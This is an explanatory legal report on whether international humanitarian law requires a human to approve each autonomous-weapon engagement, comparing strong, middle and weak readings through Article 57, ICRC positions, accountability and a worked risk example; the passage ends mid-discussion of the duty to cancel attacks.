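# Does International Humanitarian Law Require a Human to Make Every Targeting Decision?

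## What the claim says and which law it refers to

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. It is also called the laws of war or the laws of armed conflict (Shany, *Programmed to Obey*, 2025). Its general rules do not explicitly mention autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Yet campaigners, lawyers and officials often state that IHL already requires a human decision behind lethal force, and some conclude that a weapon that chooses its own targets is unlawful for that reason alone.

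The philosopher Peter Asaro, in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), found an "implicit requirement for human judgement" in IHL. Three years earlier, he had co-founded a campaign group, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell subtitled *Banning Autonomous Killing* (2014) "The Legal and Ethical Requirement That Humans Make Near-Time Lethal Decisions". Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who oversaw the rewrite of US policy on autonomous weapons, said in a March 2026 interview with Jordan Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that US domestic law and IHL "essentially require human responsibility and accountability for the use of force".

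An army could meet the requirement Horowitz describes and still break the one in O'Connell's subtitle. The claim comes in at least three versions:

- **Strong claim:** IHL requires a human to approve each engagement, that is, each single application of force to a target.
- **Middle claim:** IHL requires a human to judge the lawfulness of every possible engagement, but the human may make that judgement in advance.
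- **Weak claim:** IHL binds humans, who stay responsible for what their weapons do, and is silent on how they divide decisions between themselves and machines.

In the same interview, Horowitz describes a weapon that flies to an area, switches on its seeker and runs an image classifier over successive pictures until it finds a Russian tank, which it destroys. Suppose a commander launches ten of them. Under the strong claim, the commander breaks the law unless an operator approves each tank before the munition dives. Under the middle claim, the commander needs no further approvals, but must have judged before launch that anything that might trigger the classifier, anywhere in that area while the munitions are airborne, would be something the army could lawfully strike. Under the weak claim, it makes no legal difference whether a person or a classifier recognised the tank, as long as the strikes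 comply with the rules and someone is accountable for them. A commander who releases an unreliable weapon over a crowded town breaks IHL under all three claims, including the weak one.

### Who makes which claim

Asaro makes the strong claim, arguing for a duty not to let a machine initiate lethal force unless a human has determined, "in each and every case", that the force is legitimate. But he draws that duty from the human rights to life and due process as well as from IHL, and he would also apply it to police and border guards. In IHL itself, he finds a vaguer "implicit requirement for human judgement", which someone who holds the middle claim could accept.

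O'Connell also makes this claim in *Banning Autonomous Weapons* (2023), calling fully autonomous weapons "inherently unlawful" under prevailing standards. She thinks human involvement would satisfy the law if it met criteria from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey: full awareness of the situation in a specific attack, the ability to notice unexpected changes, the power to suspend or abort the attack, and time to deliberate. She writes that requiring this level of involvement "amounts to a ban on autonomous systems". Her argument is limited in two ways. It relies on natural law, human rights law and the rules on starting wars as well as IHL, and it concerns learning systems that roam without limits of time or place and can override their original programming, not weapons like a ship's anti-missile gun.

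The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation whose mandate includes promoting IHL, makes the middle claim, although half of its position sounds like the strong claim when read alone. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper first published in October 2025, the ICRC holds that humans must determine whether attacks are lawful and that these determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes". It also holds that commanders must "anticipate and assess in advance the lawfulness of all possible strikes", which would be pointless if somebody had to approve each strike as it came. Emily Defina, an ICRC legal adviser, wrote in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that human control is "required legally, ethically and operationally". She makes a stricter version of the middle claim, insisting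 that the user must exercise control at the point of use and that earlier human input cannot replace it. But the controls she lists, such as limits on target types, duration and area, do not include approval of every strike.

Horowitz's requirement is the weak claim, and he says it applies equally to a bow and arrow. *Command Responsibility* (2021) gives a scholarly version of it, saying that "Commanders do not have direct control over each engagement" and that the law instead holds them to broader control of operations and responsibility for their forces' compliance. A 2026 Responsible Statecraft commentary, *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?*, traces the premise that lethal force requires a human who can be "identified, interrogated, and held to account" to the American Lieber Code of 1863. This sounds more demanding, but it mostly requires someone who can answer for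 the attack afterwards and explain its basis, and it does not rule out a decision made hours before the strike.

The law professor Eric Talbot Jensen disputes even the middle version. In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), he argues that the rules on precautions require someone or something to complete a prescribed analysis, and that weapons may one day do so as well as people. His argument is consistent with the weak claim but not with the other two.

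Some statements that look like versions of the claim are predictions about performance. Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026), for example, argues that autonomous weapons, under current conditions, would do so little to spare civilians that using them would probably violate international law. Better engineering could answer that objection but not Asaro's, because on the strong claim even a flawless machine would lack the required human approval.

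Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, has used several of these arguments. Its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, as Schmitt quotes it in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2013), predicted that fully autonomous weapons would be "unable to meet legal standards", which is a claim about performance. Its *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) proposes that states adopt a requirement of human control, which it says "would" protect dignity and help compliance. Another of its reports argues from existing law. That report concludes that weapons without meaningful human control would contravene the Martens Clause, which keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific treaty covers a matter. Because there is no agreed definition of meaningful human control, this conclusion could support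 either the strong claim or the middle one.

### The law in question

IHL comes mainly from treaties and customary law. Treaties bind the states that join them. Customary law develops from what states generally do because they believe the law requires it, and it binds even states that never joined a treaty containing the same rules.

The most relevant treaty is Additional Protocol I, which states adopted in 1977 to supplement the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and which contains the main rules on attacks. The United States and Türkiye, among others, are not parties, but the core rules bind them as customary law. This is why the ICRC cites both an article of the Protocol and a rule from its own study of customary law. Customary law seldom has one authoritative wording, so an argument that depends on a phrase in the Protocol, such as the reference in Article 57 to "those who plan or decide upon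 an attack", is stronger against a party than against the United States.

The Protocol defines "attack" as any act of violence against the adversary, whether offensive or defensive. Lawyers disagree about whether five strikes by one weapon count as one attack or five.

This report refers throughout to three rules on attacks, which apply, for example, when an artillery commander wants to destroy an ammunition depot on the edge of a village.

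*Distinction* allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, so a commander may shell a military depot but not a village market. The rule also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) calls this the most important part of the rule for autonomous weapons.

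*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", in the ICRC wording that Jensen quotes. For example, destroying a depot that supplies a whole offensive might justify some risk to the nearest houses, but destroying a shed with two crates of rifle rounds would not justify much.

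The rule of *precautions* requires an attacker to take feasible care to avoid harming civilians. For example, a commander planning to shell a suspected depot near a market should check that the building is a depot, consider using a smaller shell or firing when the market is empty, and call off the attack if refugees appear on the road.

### Autonomous weapons and the loop

The ICRC and the Pentagon define an autonomous weapon system in nearly the same words. The Pentagon's directive, which Hammerton quotes in *LAWS Need Laws*, defines it as a weapon that, after someone has activated it, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". In the ICRC's account, a person activates the weapon, its sensors pick up heat, shape, movement or radio signals, and it applies force when those readings match a target profile, which is a generalised description such as the radar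 signature or outline of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not choose which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where it will happen. None of this requires artificial intelligence, and the ICRC counts landmines as crude autonomous weapons.

Governments have not agreed on a definition of their own. Their expert group in Geneva adopted a report on 4 September 2026 after three years of sessions. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?"

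Much of the debate uses the image of a loop, the cycle of finding, choosing and striking a target:

- With a human **in the loop**, the weapon cannot fire until a person authorises that engagement. The crews of Predator and Reaper drones worked this way when Asaro wrote.
- With a human **on the loop**, the weapon fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on warships, can run like this. An operator facing too many incoming missiles switches on an algorithm that targets them.
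- With the human **out of the loop**, nobody intervenes after activation. The tank-hunting munition is an example, since no one can recall it.

The strong claim requires a human in the loop for every engagement. The middle claim can tolerate the other arrangements, provided the advance judgement was sound. But the loop terms fit the legal claims imperfectly, because they describe who can step in, and the strong claim is about who approved the target. Horowitz's example of a radar-guided missile shows the gap. The pilot believes that a particular enemy radar is a legitimate target and fires; the missile then finds a radar and destroys it with no human supervision at all. A human approved that engagement, so the strong claim is arguably satisfied, although no human could have stopped it. (If the missile finds a different radar from the one the pilot had in mind, matters are less clear.)

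The Lieber Institute's *Future of Warfare and Law Series* lists "meaningful human control", "human oversight", "human agency" and "appropriate human judgment" among the terms states have proposed, and reports that none has majority support.

### Law, policy and ethics

What IHL now requires, what a government requires of its own forces, and what would be right are three separate questions. People who debate autonomous weapons often answer one of them with evidence about another.

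US policy is the usual source of confusion. The Pentagon's directive has required weapon designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Hammerton rejects the quick reading that this requires a human in the loop, and O'Connell, who dislikes the policy, quotes the official gloss that such judgement "does not require manual human 'control' of the weapons system". Policy can also change quickly. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a Pentagon memo of January 2026 apparently removed the requirement. Even if it did, US obligations under IHL are the same as before.

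Ethical statements usually contain the word "should". The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, addressed the UN Security Council on 24 November 2026. The ICRC (2026) gave her statement a title to the effect that nothing used in war should take the fighting "beyond the limits of human control". Nine days later, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on its law blog, called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Neither the title nor the call for a ban describes existing law. In its position paper, the ICRC places ethical concerns and the Martens Clause outside the legal analysis.

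Major Bryan Jack, a US Army legal adviser, writes in the Lieber Institute post that the debate "almost invariably boils down to" what the law ought to be. Jack, who opposes new restrictions, overstates the point, because Asaro and O'Connell both argue from law they believe exists. But he is right that many of the slogans are about what the law ought to be.

### What depends on the answer

Horowitz counts around 40 militaries that have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. If the strong claim were true, those militaries would be breaking the law whenever such a weapon engaged a target that no human had approved. Some of the weapons themselves would still be lawful, under the distinction Schmitt insists on between a weapon that is unlawful in itself and a lawful weapon used unlawfully. A Phalanx, for example, could go back to firing on an operator's command. But a munition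 built to find and attack targets nobody has yet identified, without a data link, could not lawfully be used for that purpose.

If the strong claim is right, a treaty banning weapons that engage targets without human approval would restate existing law, though it might make that law clearer and easier to enforce. If the middle claim is right, a treaty would partly restate existing law and partly add to it. The ICRC wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, many of which it thinks are indiscriminate and so already unlawful. It also wants fixed limits on targets, duration and area that current law leaves to the commander's assessment. If only the weak claim is right, a requirement of human approval would be new law, binding at first only on the states that join the treaty.

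Campaigners' calls for a treaty don't show whether existing law already requires a human to make every targeting decision, because states sometimes write down rules that already bind them. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) is a recent example of such a call. Asaro and O'Connell have also asked for treaties, while maintaining that existing law already supports the same requirement.

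The answer has also begun to matter in contracts. In 2026, after the AI developer Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons, its competitor OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the Pentagon may not use the company's system to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". That clause covers every engagement if the strong claim is correct, but it may cover very little if only the weak claim is correct and the Pentagon has indeed dropped its own requirement.

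## What the rules on attacks say and whom they bind

Few of IHL's rules on attacks specify who must apply them. Article 57(2)(a) of Additional Protocol I is an exception. It places three duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so it is the treaty provision most likely to require human judgement, if any does. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, report on a 2022 workshop in Stockholm where legal experts discussed why a machine could not take over every duty in IHL. The experts who argued that some duties belong explicitly to humans cited this provision most often.

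### The three duties

The first duty is to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) argue in *Out of the Loop* that an attacker using an autonomous weapon would have to switch on every sensor that makes identification more reliable. They say the attacker would also have to send a reconnaissance drone first if it could narrow down where the enemy forces are, unless the risk to the drone outweighed the gain or the army needed it more elsewhere.

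The second duty is to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that an attacker may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-operated one would cause less civilian harm, unless switching would lower the chance of success or put the operator at significant risk. The ICRC agrees that the duty may sometimes require a weapon that lets a person step in before the strike. But the comparison can also favour the autonomous weapon, for instance if it has better sensors. The duty therefore has no built-in preference for human control. This doesn't refute the strong claim, since the duty only governs the choice among otherwise lawful weapons.

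The third duty is to refrain from deciding to launch a disproportionate attack. US forces already use a standard procedure to estimate civilian harm, based on the weapon's precision and blast, the likelihood that civilians are in nearby buildings, and what those buildings are made of. Schmitt and Thurnher have no doubt that a machine could run such a calculation. But someone must still weigh the harm against the military advantage, which changes with the fighting. For example, an attack that destroys a command post and kills five civilians brings a greater advantage early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest programming the weapon with limits on civilian harm that a human has already judged proportionate for each type of target. They write that a limit of one civilian per tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting.

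### A dispute about rank

At the diplomatic conference that negotiated the Protocol, several delegations objected to the phrase "those who plan or decide". According to the conference record, which Jensen quotes, the Swiss delegation complained that the wording was ambiguous and might make junior personnel bear a responsibility that belonged to their superiors. It said Switzerland would read the duties as binding only the high command. Afghanistan, Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden raised similar concerns.

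According to paragraph 2197 of the ICRC's 1987 Commentary on the Protocol, the wording survived because a very large majority of delegations wanted one provision to cover all situations, including close combat, where even a junior officer may have to make grave decisions about civilians. The Commentary adds that the high command must therefore train its personnel well enough for the lowest ranks to act correctly.

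The delegates were arguing about which people the duty should bind, and none of the statements that Jensen quotes concerns whether the decider has to be a person. The delegates seem to have assumed that people would make these decisions, which is weaker than a rule requiring it. The debate can still be read as supporting a human-judgement requirement, because the majority wanted the duty to follow the decision down the ranks to whoever makes it, and if a weapon makes it, no person at that level carries the duty. But the commander who launches an autonomous weapon has decided upon an attack, so the duty still binds someone.

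Jensen reads the phrase more broadly still, to include local, operational and strategic commanders as well as the people who research, produce, review and approve weapons. The phrase clearly covers the commanders, but an engineer who tuned an image classifier three years before a war has not planned or decided upon an attack in any ordinary sense.

### The case against a duty of human judgement

Jensen published two articles on the question in 2020. One of them, *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)*, reviews what scholars, campaigners and above all states have said, and finds that states have reached no consensus on the legal role of human decisions. It concludes that the law does not currently require a human decision to select and engage a target. The argument from lack of consensus is stronger for customary law than for treaties. Persistent disagreement counts against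 a customary rule, which needs general acceptance, but a treaty's text still binds its parties when they disagree about what it means.

In his other article, on precautions, Jensen argues from the text that the rules prescribe an analysis but not who performs it. He tests this view against each duty in turn and finds no legal obstacle to autonomous weapons. Proportionality seems the hardest case, because lawyers usually ask what a "reasonable military commander" would have concluded. In response, Jensen cites the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who argues that the principle is not intrinsically tied to commanders' judgement and that lawyers could adapt the test to machines.

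Article 57(3) requires an attacker who can choose between several targets offering a similar advantage to choose the one least dangerous to civilians. Jensen accepts that this choice inherently takes judgement and that an autonomous weapon would have to be able to make it correctly. His test is the "best application possible" of the law rather than the "best application humanly possible". Under this test, if a machine told tanks from tractors more reliably than a crew could, the crew's involvement would have no legal value of its own. But Jensen writes that the test "should be" the legal standard, so here he too is describing the law he would like.

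Schmitt and Thurnher also oppose a ban, but for a different reason. They accept that the rules on attacks call for subjective judgements, and they doubt that machines will be able to make them in the foreseeable future. They say humans still make these judgements, but earlier, when they program the weapon's thresholds, when they adjust them for a mission, and above all when a commander orders the weapon into a particular battle. The weapon's own calculations only determine when it holds fire or requests guidance. A commander who cannot adjust the thresholds must decide whether they suit the battlefield, and must not use the weapon if they do not.

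Schmitt and Thurnher's position is much closer to the middle claim than to Jensen's. It differs from the middle claim mainly in that they base the human role on the limits of technology, and accept that a revolutionary change in artificial intelligence could alter that role. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the US government holds a similar position, that IHL already requires human judgement about distinction, proportionality and precautions but sets no fixed standard of control. On this view, how much judgement is enough varies with the weapon and the mission.

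### The ICRC's reply

In the ICRC's view, machines may carry out technical tasks but may not determine whether an attack is lawful. It argues that because states and armed groups are abstract entities, applying IHL depends on what people decide and do. Article 57 refers to some of those people.

The ICRC holds that applying IHL's definitions requires assessments of context and values that nobody can reduce entirely to a formula. For example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them remains protected from attack, but one who steals them to help the enemy is a lawful target for as long as the theft lasts. Sensor data may look much the same for a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender and one about to shoulder it. Some states regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while others, including the United States, regard it as a request to talk.

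Objects raise the same problem to different degrees. An enemy submarine is a military objective by its nature and will probably still be one when the weapon reaches it. A utility truck that soldiers have borrowed is a military objective only while they use it, and a similar truck may be carrying a family out of the area. The ICRC therefore thinks that users can judge strikes on tanks, radars and warships in advance far more safely than strikes on converted civilian vehicles. It has difficulty envisaging realistic combat in which forces could use autonomous weapons against people without a significant risk of violations.

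### From binding a human to requiring a judgement each time

Nobody in this debate disputes that IHL binds humans. Jensen himself relies on this point when he argues that commanders remain responsible for the autonomous weapons they use.

This does not mean that a human must make the judgement. People often meet legal duties with the help of machines. An airline must keep its aircraft airworthy, for example, but it may use a scanner to find cracks in a wing. Whether a duty requires a person's own judgement depends on its wording, and the three duties are worded differently. The duty to verify concerns effort and reliability, so a sensor can do much of the checking, and a commander who ignored a better sensor could break the rule. The duty to choose suitable weapons requires a choice before the weapon does anything, so a person is involved at least once unless the army has also automated its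 planning.

The wording on proportionality supports a duty of human judgement more strongly than the wording of the other rules, and more strongly than the ICRC's general point that IHL works through people. Those who decide must refrain from launching an attack that "may be expected" to cause harm that is excessive compared with the advantage "anticipated". The most natural reading is that these people, or others on whom they reasonably rely, must form that expectation and make that comparison. Software can inform them, but a commander who launched an attack with no view about whether the harm would be excessive, and without relying on anyone else's view, would not have done what the text requires.

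Much of the ICRC's argument from context is about what machines are able to do. For example, the ICRC writes that only humans can reliably assess the context of an apparent surrender. That may be true of present weapons, but better machines could make it false. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges this whole group of objections, including the claim that machines will never comply with IHL because they lack human understanding and compassion.

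Jensen quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian on a problem that better sensors would not solve. A learning system needs examples that somebody has labelled as proportionate or excessive, but the law may have left those terms vague on purpose, so that commanders can use their judgement and others can challenge it later. If engineers chose the labels, they would be making the value judgement themselves, and a commander who used the weapon would be adopting that judgement, perhaps without knowing what it was.

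The ICRC also cites little authority for its central proposition, that human decision-makers must determine whether attacks are lawful. It supports this with three of its own publications, and cites Article 57 for the narrower point that some rules refer to human decision-makers. It acknowledges that states disagree about which limits on autonomous weapons follow from existing IHL.

The last step, from "a human must judge" to "a human must judge each time", has the least support. Article 57(2)(a) attaches its duties to planning and deciding upon an attack, and a person can do both before a weapon has found anything. The ICRC treats every engagement as a separate attack and still accepts that a commander may judge them all in advance. (The separate duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful raises a question of timing, which Article 57(2)(a) does not answer.)

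Article 51(4) offers a better textual argument for the strong claim. It prohibits attacks that are not directed at "a specific military objective". According to Bruun and colleagues, some lawyers think a class of targets, such as a type of tank, can be specific enough, while others argue that an autonomous weapon must be directed at one particular target. On the second reading, a commander could not lawfully send a weapon to look for whatever tanks it might find. Someone would have to pick out each tank first, which comes close to approving each engagement. But this reading would also seem to outlaw every anti-vehicle mine, since nobody who lays one knows which vehicle will set it off, and states have chosen to regulate those mines rather than ban them.

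### Where lawyers agree

Bruun and colleagues, who organised the Stockholm workshop for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found more agreement among its 27 legal experts from governments, international organisations and universities than the public debate would suggest. The experts all accepted that autonomous weapons may supplement but not replace human decisions about force. They also seemed to agree, to varying degrees, that an army could not fully automate its compliance with IHL. States appeared to agree that IHL allows people to use autonomous functions to inform, support and carry out parts of the decisions it requires.

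The experts discussed the rule that an attacker must presume a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Most, if not all, thought engineers might be able to program a weapon to register doubt and hold fire, but they wanted this as an extra safeguard, not a replacement for a person's evaluation.

The experts disagreed about where the limits lie. Some held that a judgement stays valid only if a person makes it reasonably close in time to the attack. The United States and the United Kingdom see no bar to relying heavily on machines, or to making judgements well in advance, as long as decisions reflect human agency and humans remain accountable. Participants also disagreed about the more basic question of whether the limits are legal at all, since some thought the only current obstacle was the state of the technology.

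These findings count against Jensen's position, because the experts thought that IHL preserves a role for human agency. They barely support the strong claim, since a person can exercise agency without approving every strike. They are also only evidence of opinion, and the workshop was small and held in English, with some smaller governments unable to send a legal adviser.

### Accountability

Some advocates base a requirement of human control on accountability. They reason that no human can answer for a strike that no human approved, so the law must require approval. In a 2016 briefing paper that Jensen quotes, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes describe accountability as a process that holds people responsible after the event and so guides their behaviour beforehand. They also argue that pressing a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not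 human control.

The researcher Merel Ekelhof responds with the example of an F-16 pilot. A targeting cell that includes a lawyer has reviewed the target. Staff brief the pilot and load the details into the aircraft. Bad weather hides the target, so the pilot relies on the aircraft's computer to determine when to release the weapon, on the guidance system to steer it, and on colleagues' judgement that the target is lawful. The pilot never gathers intelligence or carries out a legal analysis. Ekelhof concludes that militaries distribute control across many people, and Jensen uses the example to show that responsibility does not rest only with whoever delivers the weapon.

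The example shows that the person who fires need not be the person who judges. It does not refute the strong claim, because the people in the targeting cell chose this target and approved an attack on it. When an autonomous weapon finds its own target, no person has chosen that particular target or approved an attack on it.

Schmitt and Thurnher answer the accountability argument more directly. A person who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is responsible for them. An operator who releases a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants into an area where the two mix is also responsible, as is a commander who knew of the plan and failed to stop it. Responsibility is harder to assign when a careful commander uses a well-tested weapon and it makes an error that nobody could have foreseen. No one may be criminally liable, because most crimes require intent. The law professor Laura Dickinson,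 whom Jensen cites, recommends administrative accountability for such cases, through inquiries, sanctions and institutional reform. The same difficulty arises when an ordinary missile malfunctions, though autonomous weapons may make it more common.

Human approval does not guarantee accountability either. The Lieber Institute post describes accounts of Lavender, an Israeli system that listed tens of thousands of people in Gaza as potential targets. Operators often spent only about twenty seconds on a target before authorising a strike. Because a human approved each strike, the practice met the strong claim's requirement. Roff and Moyes probably would not call it human control.

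### The Martens Clause and human rights law

Schmitt and Thurnher treat the Martens Clause as a way to fill gaps in the law, because it applies only where no treaty covers a matter. They think a weapon that satisfies all the other rules is very unlikely to be unlawful under the clause, since treaties now regulate weapons in detail. This conclusion is a little too quick, because detailed treaties can still leave a particular question open, and whether a human must make every targeting decision may be one.

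It is harder to show what the principles of humanity require. Several states and the ICRC have argued that unlimited reliance on machines would violate them, and Bruun and colleagues report that others disagree. Kurosaki argues that these principles would favour using autonomous weapons if doing so spared more civilians.

Shany and his co-author Yahli Shereshevsky make a more developed argument, based on human rights law. They accept, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons might follow the rules on attacks better than soldiers do. But IHL permits force against lawful targets without requiring it, and they object that a machine would systematically use all the force the law allows, whereas a soldier may choose not to fire. They regard this freedom to hold back as fundamental to human dignity. This argument fits the strong claim better than any other argument for human control, because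 a person who approved a whole area hours earlier cannot decide to spare a particular soldier the weapon finds there.

Shany and Shereshevsky call meaningful human control a "new and potentially revolutionary legal requirement" and do not find it in the rules on attacks. They write that it may have "some support" in the general principles of IHL and more in human rights law. IHL usually takes priority during hostilities because it is more specific, but they argue that human rights law might take priority on matters nobody anticipated when states codified IHL.

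## When the human judgement has to be made

Even if IHL requires a human to judge whether every attack is lawful, the strong claim follows only if each strike is a separate attack and the human must judge it after the weapon has found its target. If a person may judge the strike before then, only the middle claim follows. If a weapon's whole mission is a single attack, one judgement might cover a dozen strikes.

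### What counts as an attack

Article 49(1) of Additional Protocol I defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, but it does not specify when an attack starts or ends. This matters for a loitering munition, which circles over an area until its sensors detect a target and might not strike until three hours after launch. It seldom matters for a rifle, because a soldier aims, fires and hits within moments.

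The ICRC holds that an autonomous weapon carries out an attack each time it selects and engages a particular person or object, and that each attack begins when a human activates the weapon. A system that destroys five tanks over an afternoon has therefore carried out five attacks, which all began at activation, when no one knew how many there would be.

One of the ICRC's two reasons for this slightly odd result is that humans must make the legal assessments and, with an autonomous weapon, can make them only before activation. Jensen would reject the premise that humans must make the assessments. Someone who holds the strong claim could accept that premise and argue that if nobody can make the assessment once the target is known, the weapon may be unlawful.

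The other, stronger reason is a comparison with mines. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which states have also discussed autonomous weapons, adapts the ban on indiscriminate attacks to mines. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in a SIPRI report also titled *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, point out that the protocol refers to indiscriminate "use" instead of "attacks", and defines that use as any "placement" of a mine that breaks the rules. They think activating an autonomous weapon is probably the nearest equivalent to placing a mine. So states have already accepted in a treaty that a person can judge a strike before the target turns up. But they attached conditions, such as fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay live, and most states later decided that these were not enough for anti-personnel mines.

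Boulanin and colleagues also describe an approach that dates an attack from the point at which it directly endangers someone. That point could be activation, since the weapon may then strike anyone in its area who matches the target profile. It could also be later, when the weapon identifies a possible target or when it selects one to strike. Dating the attack from activation is harder to defend if an army activates the weapon at base but the weapon starts searching only when it reaches the front.

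The United States has suggested a looser view. In a 2019 working paper, which Boulanin and colleagues quote, it argued that firing a weapon once "might only be one part of an 'attack'", and that "mere activation" might not be an attack at all. This would let a commander assess a large operation as a unit. The Protocol limits such grouping by forbidding attackers from bombarding a town as if several clearly separate military objectives in it were one.

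A late starting point for an attack could also support the strong claim. If an attack begins only when the weapon selects a target, and a human must decide on each attack as it begins, then a human must be involved when the weapon selects the target. The United States does not draw this conclusion, because it rejects any fixed standard of human control.

Whether attackers assess each strike or the whole attack matters most for proportionality. Several states, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, hold that attackers should measure military advantage against the attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this within limits. If an army sends loitering munitions against a set of radars to break an air-defence system, the commander can count each strike's contribution to that larger aim. If the strikes don't share such an aim, the commander must weigh each one's advantage separately.

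### What a judgement in advance has to cover

In the ICRC's view, a weapon may lawfully destroy something that no human individually approved. But its user must first be satisfied that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the search area and at any time while the weapon is active. The user must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. Nobody can do this for an open-ended mission, and the ICRC bases its limits on that difficulty.

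The type of target matters because a target must still be a military objective when it is struck. Under the Protocol, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank usually meets this test by its nature, but a bridge may meet it only because enemy forces are about to cross. A target profile can be used to recognise a bridge by its shape, but not to determine whether the enemy plans to cross it.

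People are harder still, because their status can change within seconds. IHL forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC argues that an army might break this rule, even without ordering that no prisoners be taken, if it released a swarm that could not recognise surrender or incapacity. At that scale, the army could expect the swarm to kill many soldiers who were already out of the fight.

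The area and duration of the weapon's operation determine how many people and objects it may encounter, and how out of date the user's information will be. They also affect the military advantage weighed in the proportionality assessment, because that advantage changes as the fighting develops. Boulanin and colleagues found that the dominant approach was to avoid a fixed time limit and require the assessment to be made closer to the strike when the surroundings are more changeable and civilians are more likely to be present.

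The user must also be able to predict what the weapon will do. This involves knowing what its sensors measure, what its target profile includes, and how weather or enemy deception might mislead it. The ICRC compares using a weapon without this understanding to "blind firing". It is especially doubtful about systems that keep learning after activation and about complex swarms, whose behaviour a commander may be able to describe only in probabilities.

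The ICRC presents some of these limits as existing law and others as rules that states should add, often switching between the two within a page of its paper.

| Subject | What the ICRC finds in existing law | What it wants a treaty to add |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Whatever triggers a strike must be a military objective at that time; this is very hard to ensure unless it is military by nature | A rule allowing only targets that are military by nature |
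| People | No blanket ban, but a significant risk of violations in almost any realistic combat | A ban on autonomous weapons that target people |
| Area, duration and number of strikes | No fixed figures; the user must keep them small enough to assess every possible strike | Express limits on all three, and use only where civilians are absent |
| Predictability | A ban on using weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand and limit | An express ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons |

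### A worked example

The length of a search can greatly change the risk of a wrong match. In an invented example, a commander wants to send a weapon to search a stretch of road for enemy troop carriers. Three civilian vehicles an hour pass through the search area, and each has a 5% chance of matching the target profile. In four hours, twelve civilian vehicles pass, so the commander should expect 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 wrong matches on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 46%. In twenty minutes, one civilian vehicle passes, and the chance of a wrong match is 5%.

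Adding a second road with the same traffic would double the expected number of wrong matches. The commander could therefore offset a larger area with a shorter search, but only if the traffic stays the same. If people flee a nearby town and thirty vehicles an hour use the road, the expected number of wrong matches is 0.5 even for a twenty-minute search. A commander who could reasonably have foreseen the evacuation should have allowed for it.

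IHL sets no numerical threshold for such risks. The ICRC says an attack is indiscriminate if the user activates a weapon against a type of military vehicle when civilian vehicles "could reasonably be expected" to trigger strikes. The four-hour search seems to fail that test. The twenty-minute search is arguable, depending partly on whether the commander could have watched the road first or used a weapon with a lower error rate. Read literally, the ICRC's demand that users ensure the lawfulness of "any and all possible strikes" would rule out even a 5% risk. That looks stricter than the Protocol, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target but does not require certainty.

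Now suppose the weapon searches the open sea for the radar of a particular class of enemy warship. The ship is a military objective by nature and will very probably still be one in four hours. If the radar's signal is distinctive and no merchant ships are nearby, the chance of a wrong match is close to zero, and a longer search raises it only a little. The commander can judge that strike in advance with more confidence than many pilots have when they decide whether to attack a truck they can see.

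### The duty to call off an attack

A judgement that was sound at launch can become wrong during the search. Article 57(2)(b) provides that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Unlike Article 57(2)(a), it does not name the people it binds. The matching customary rule requires each party to the conflict to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack.

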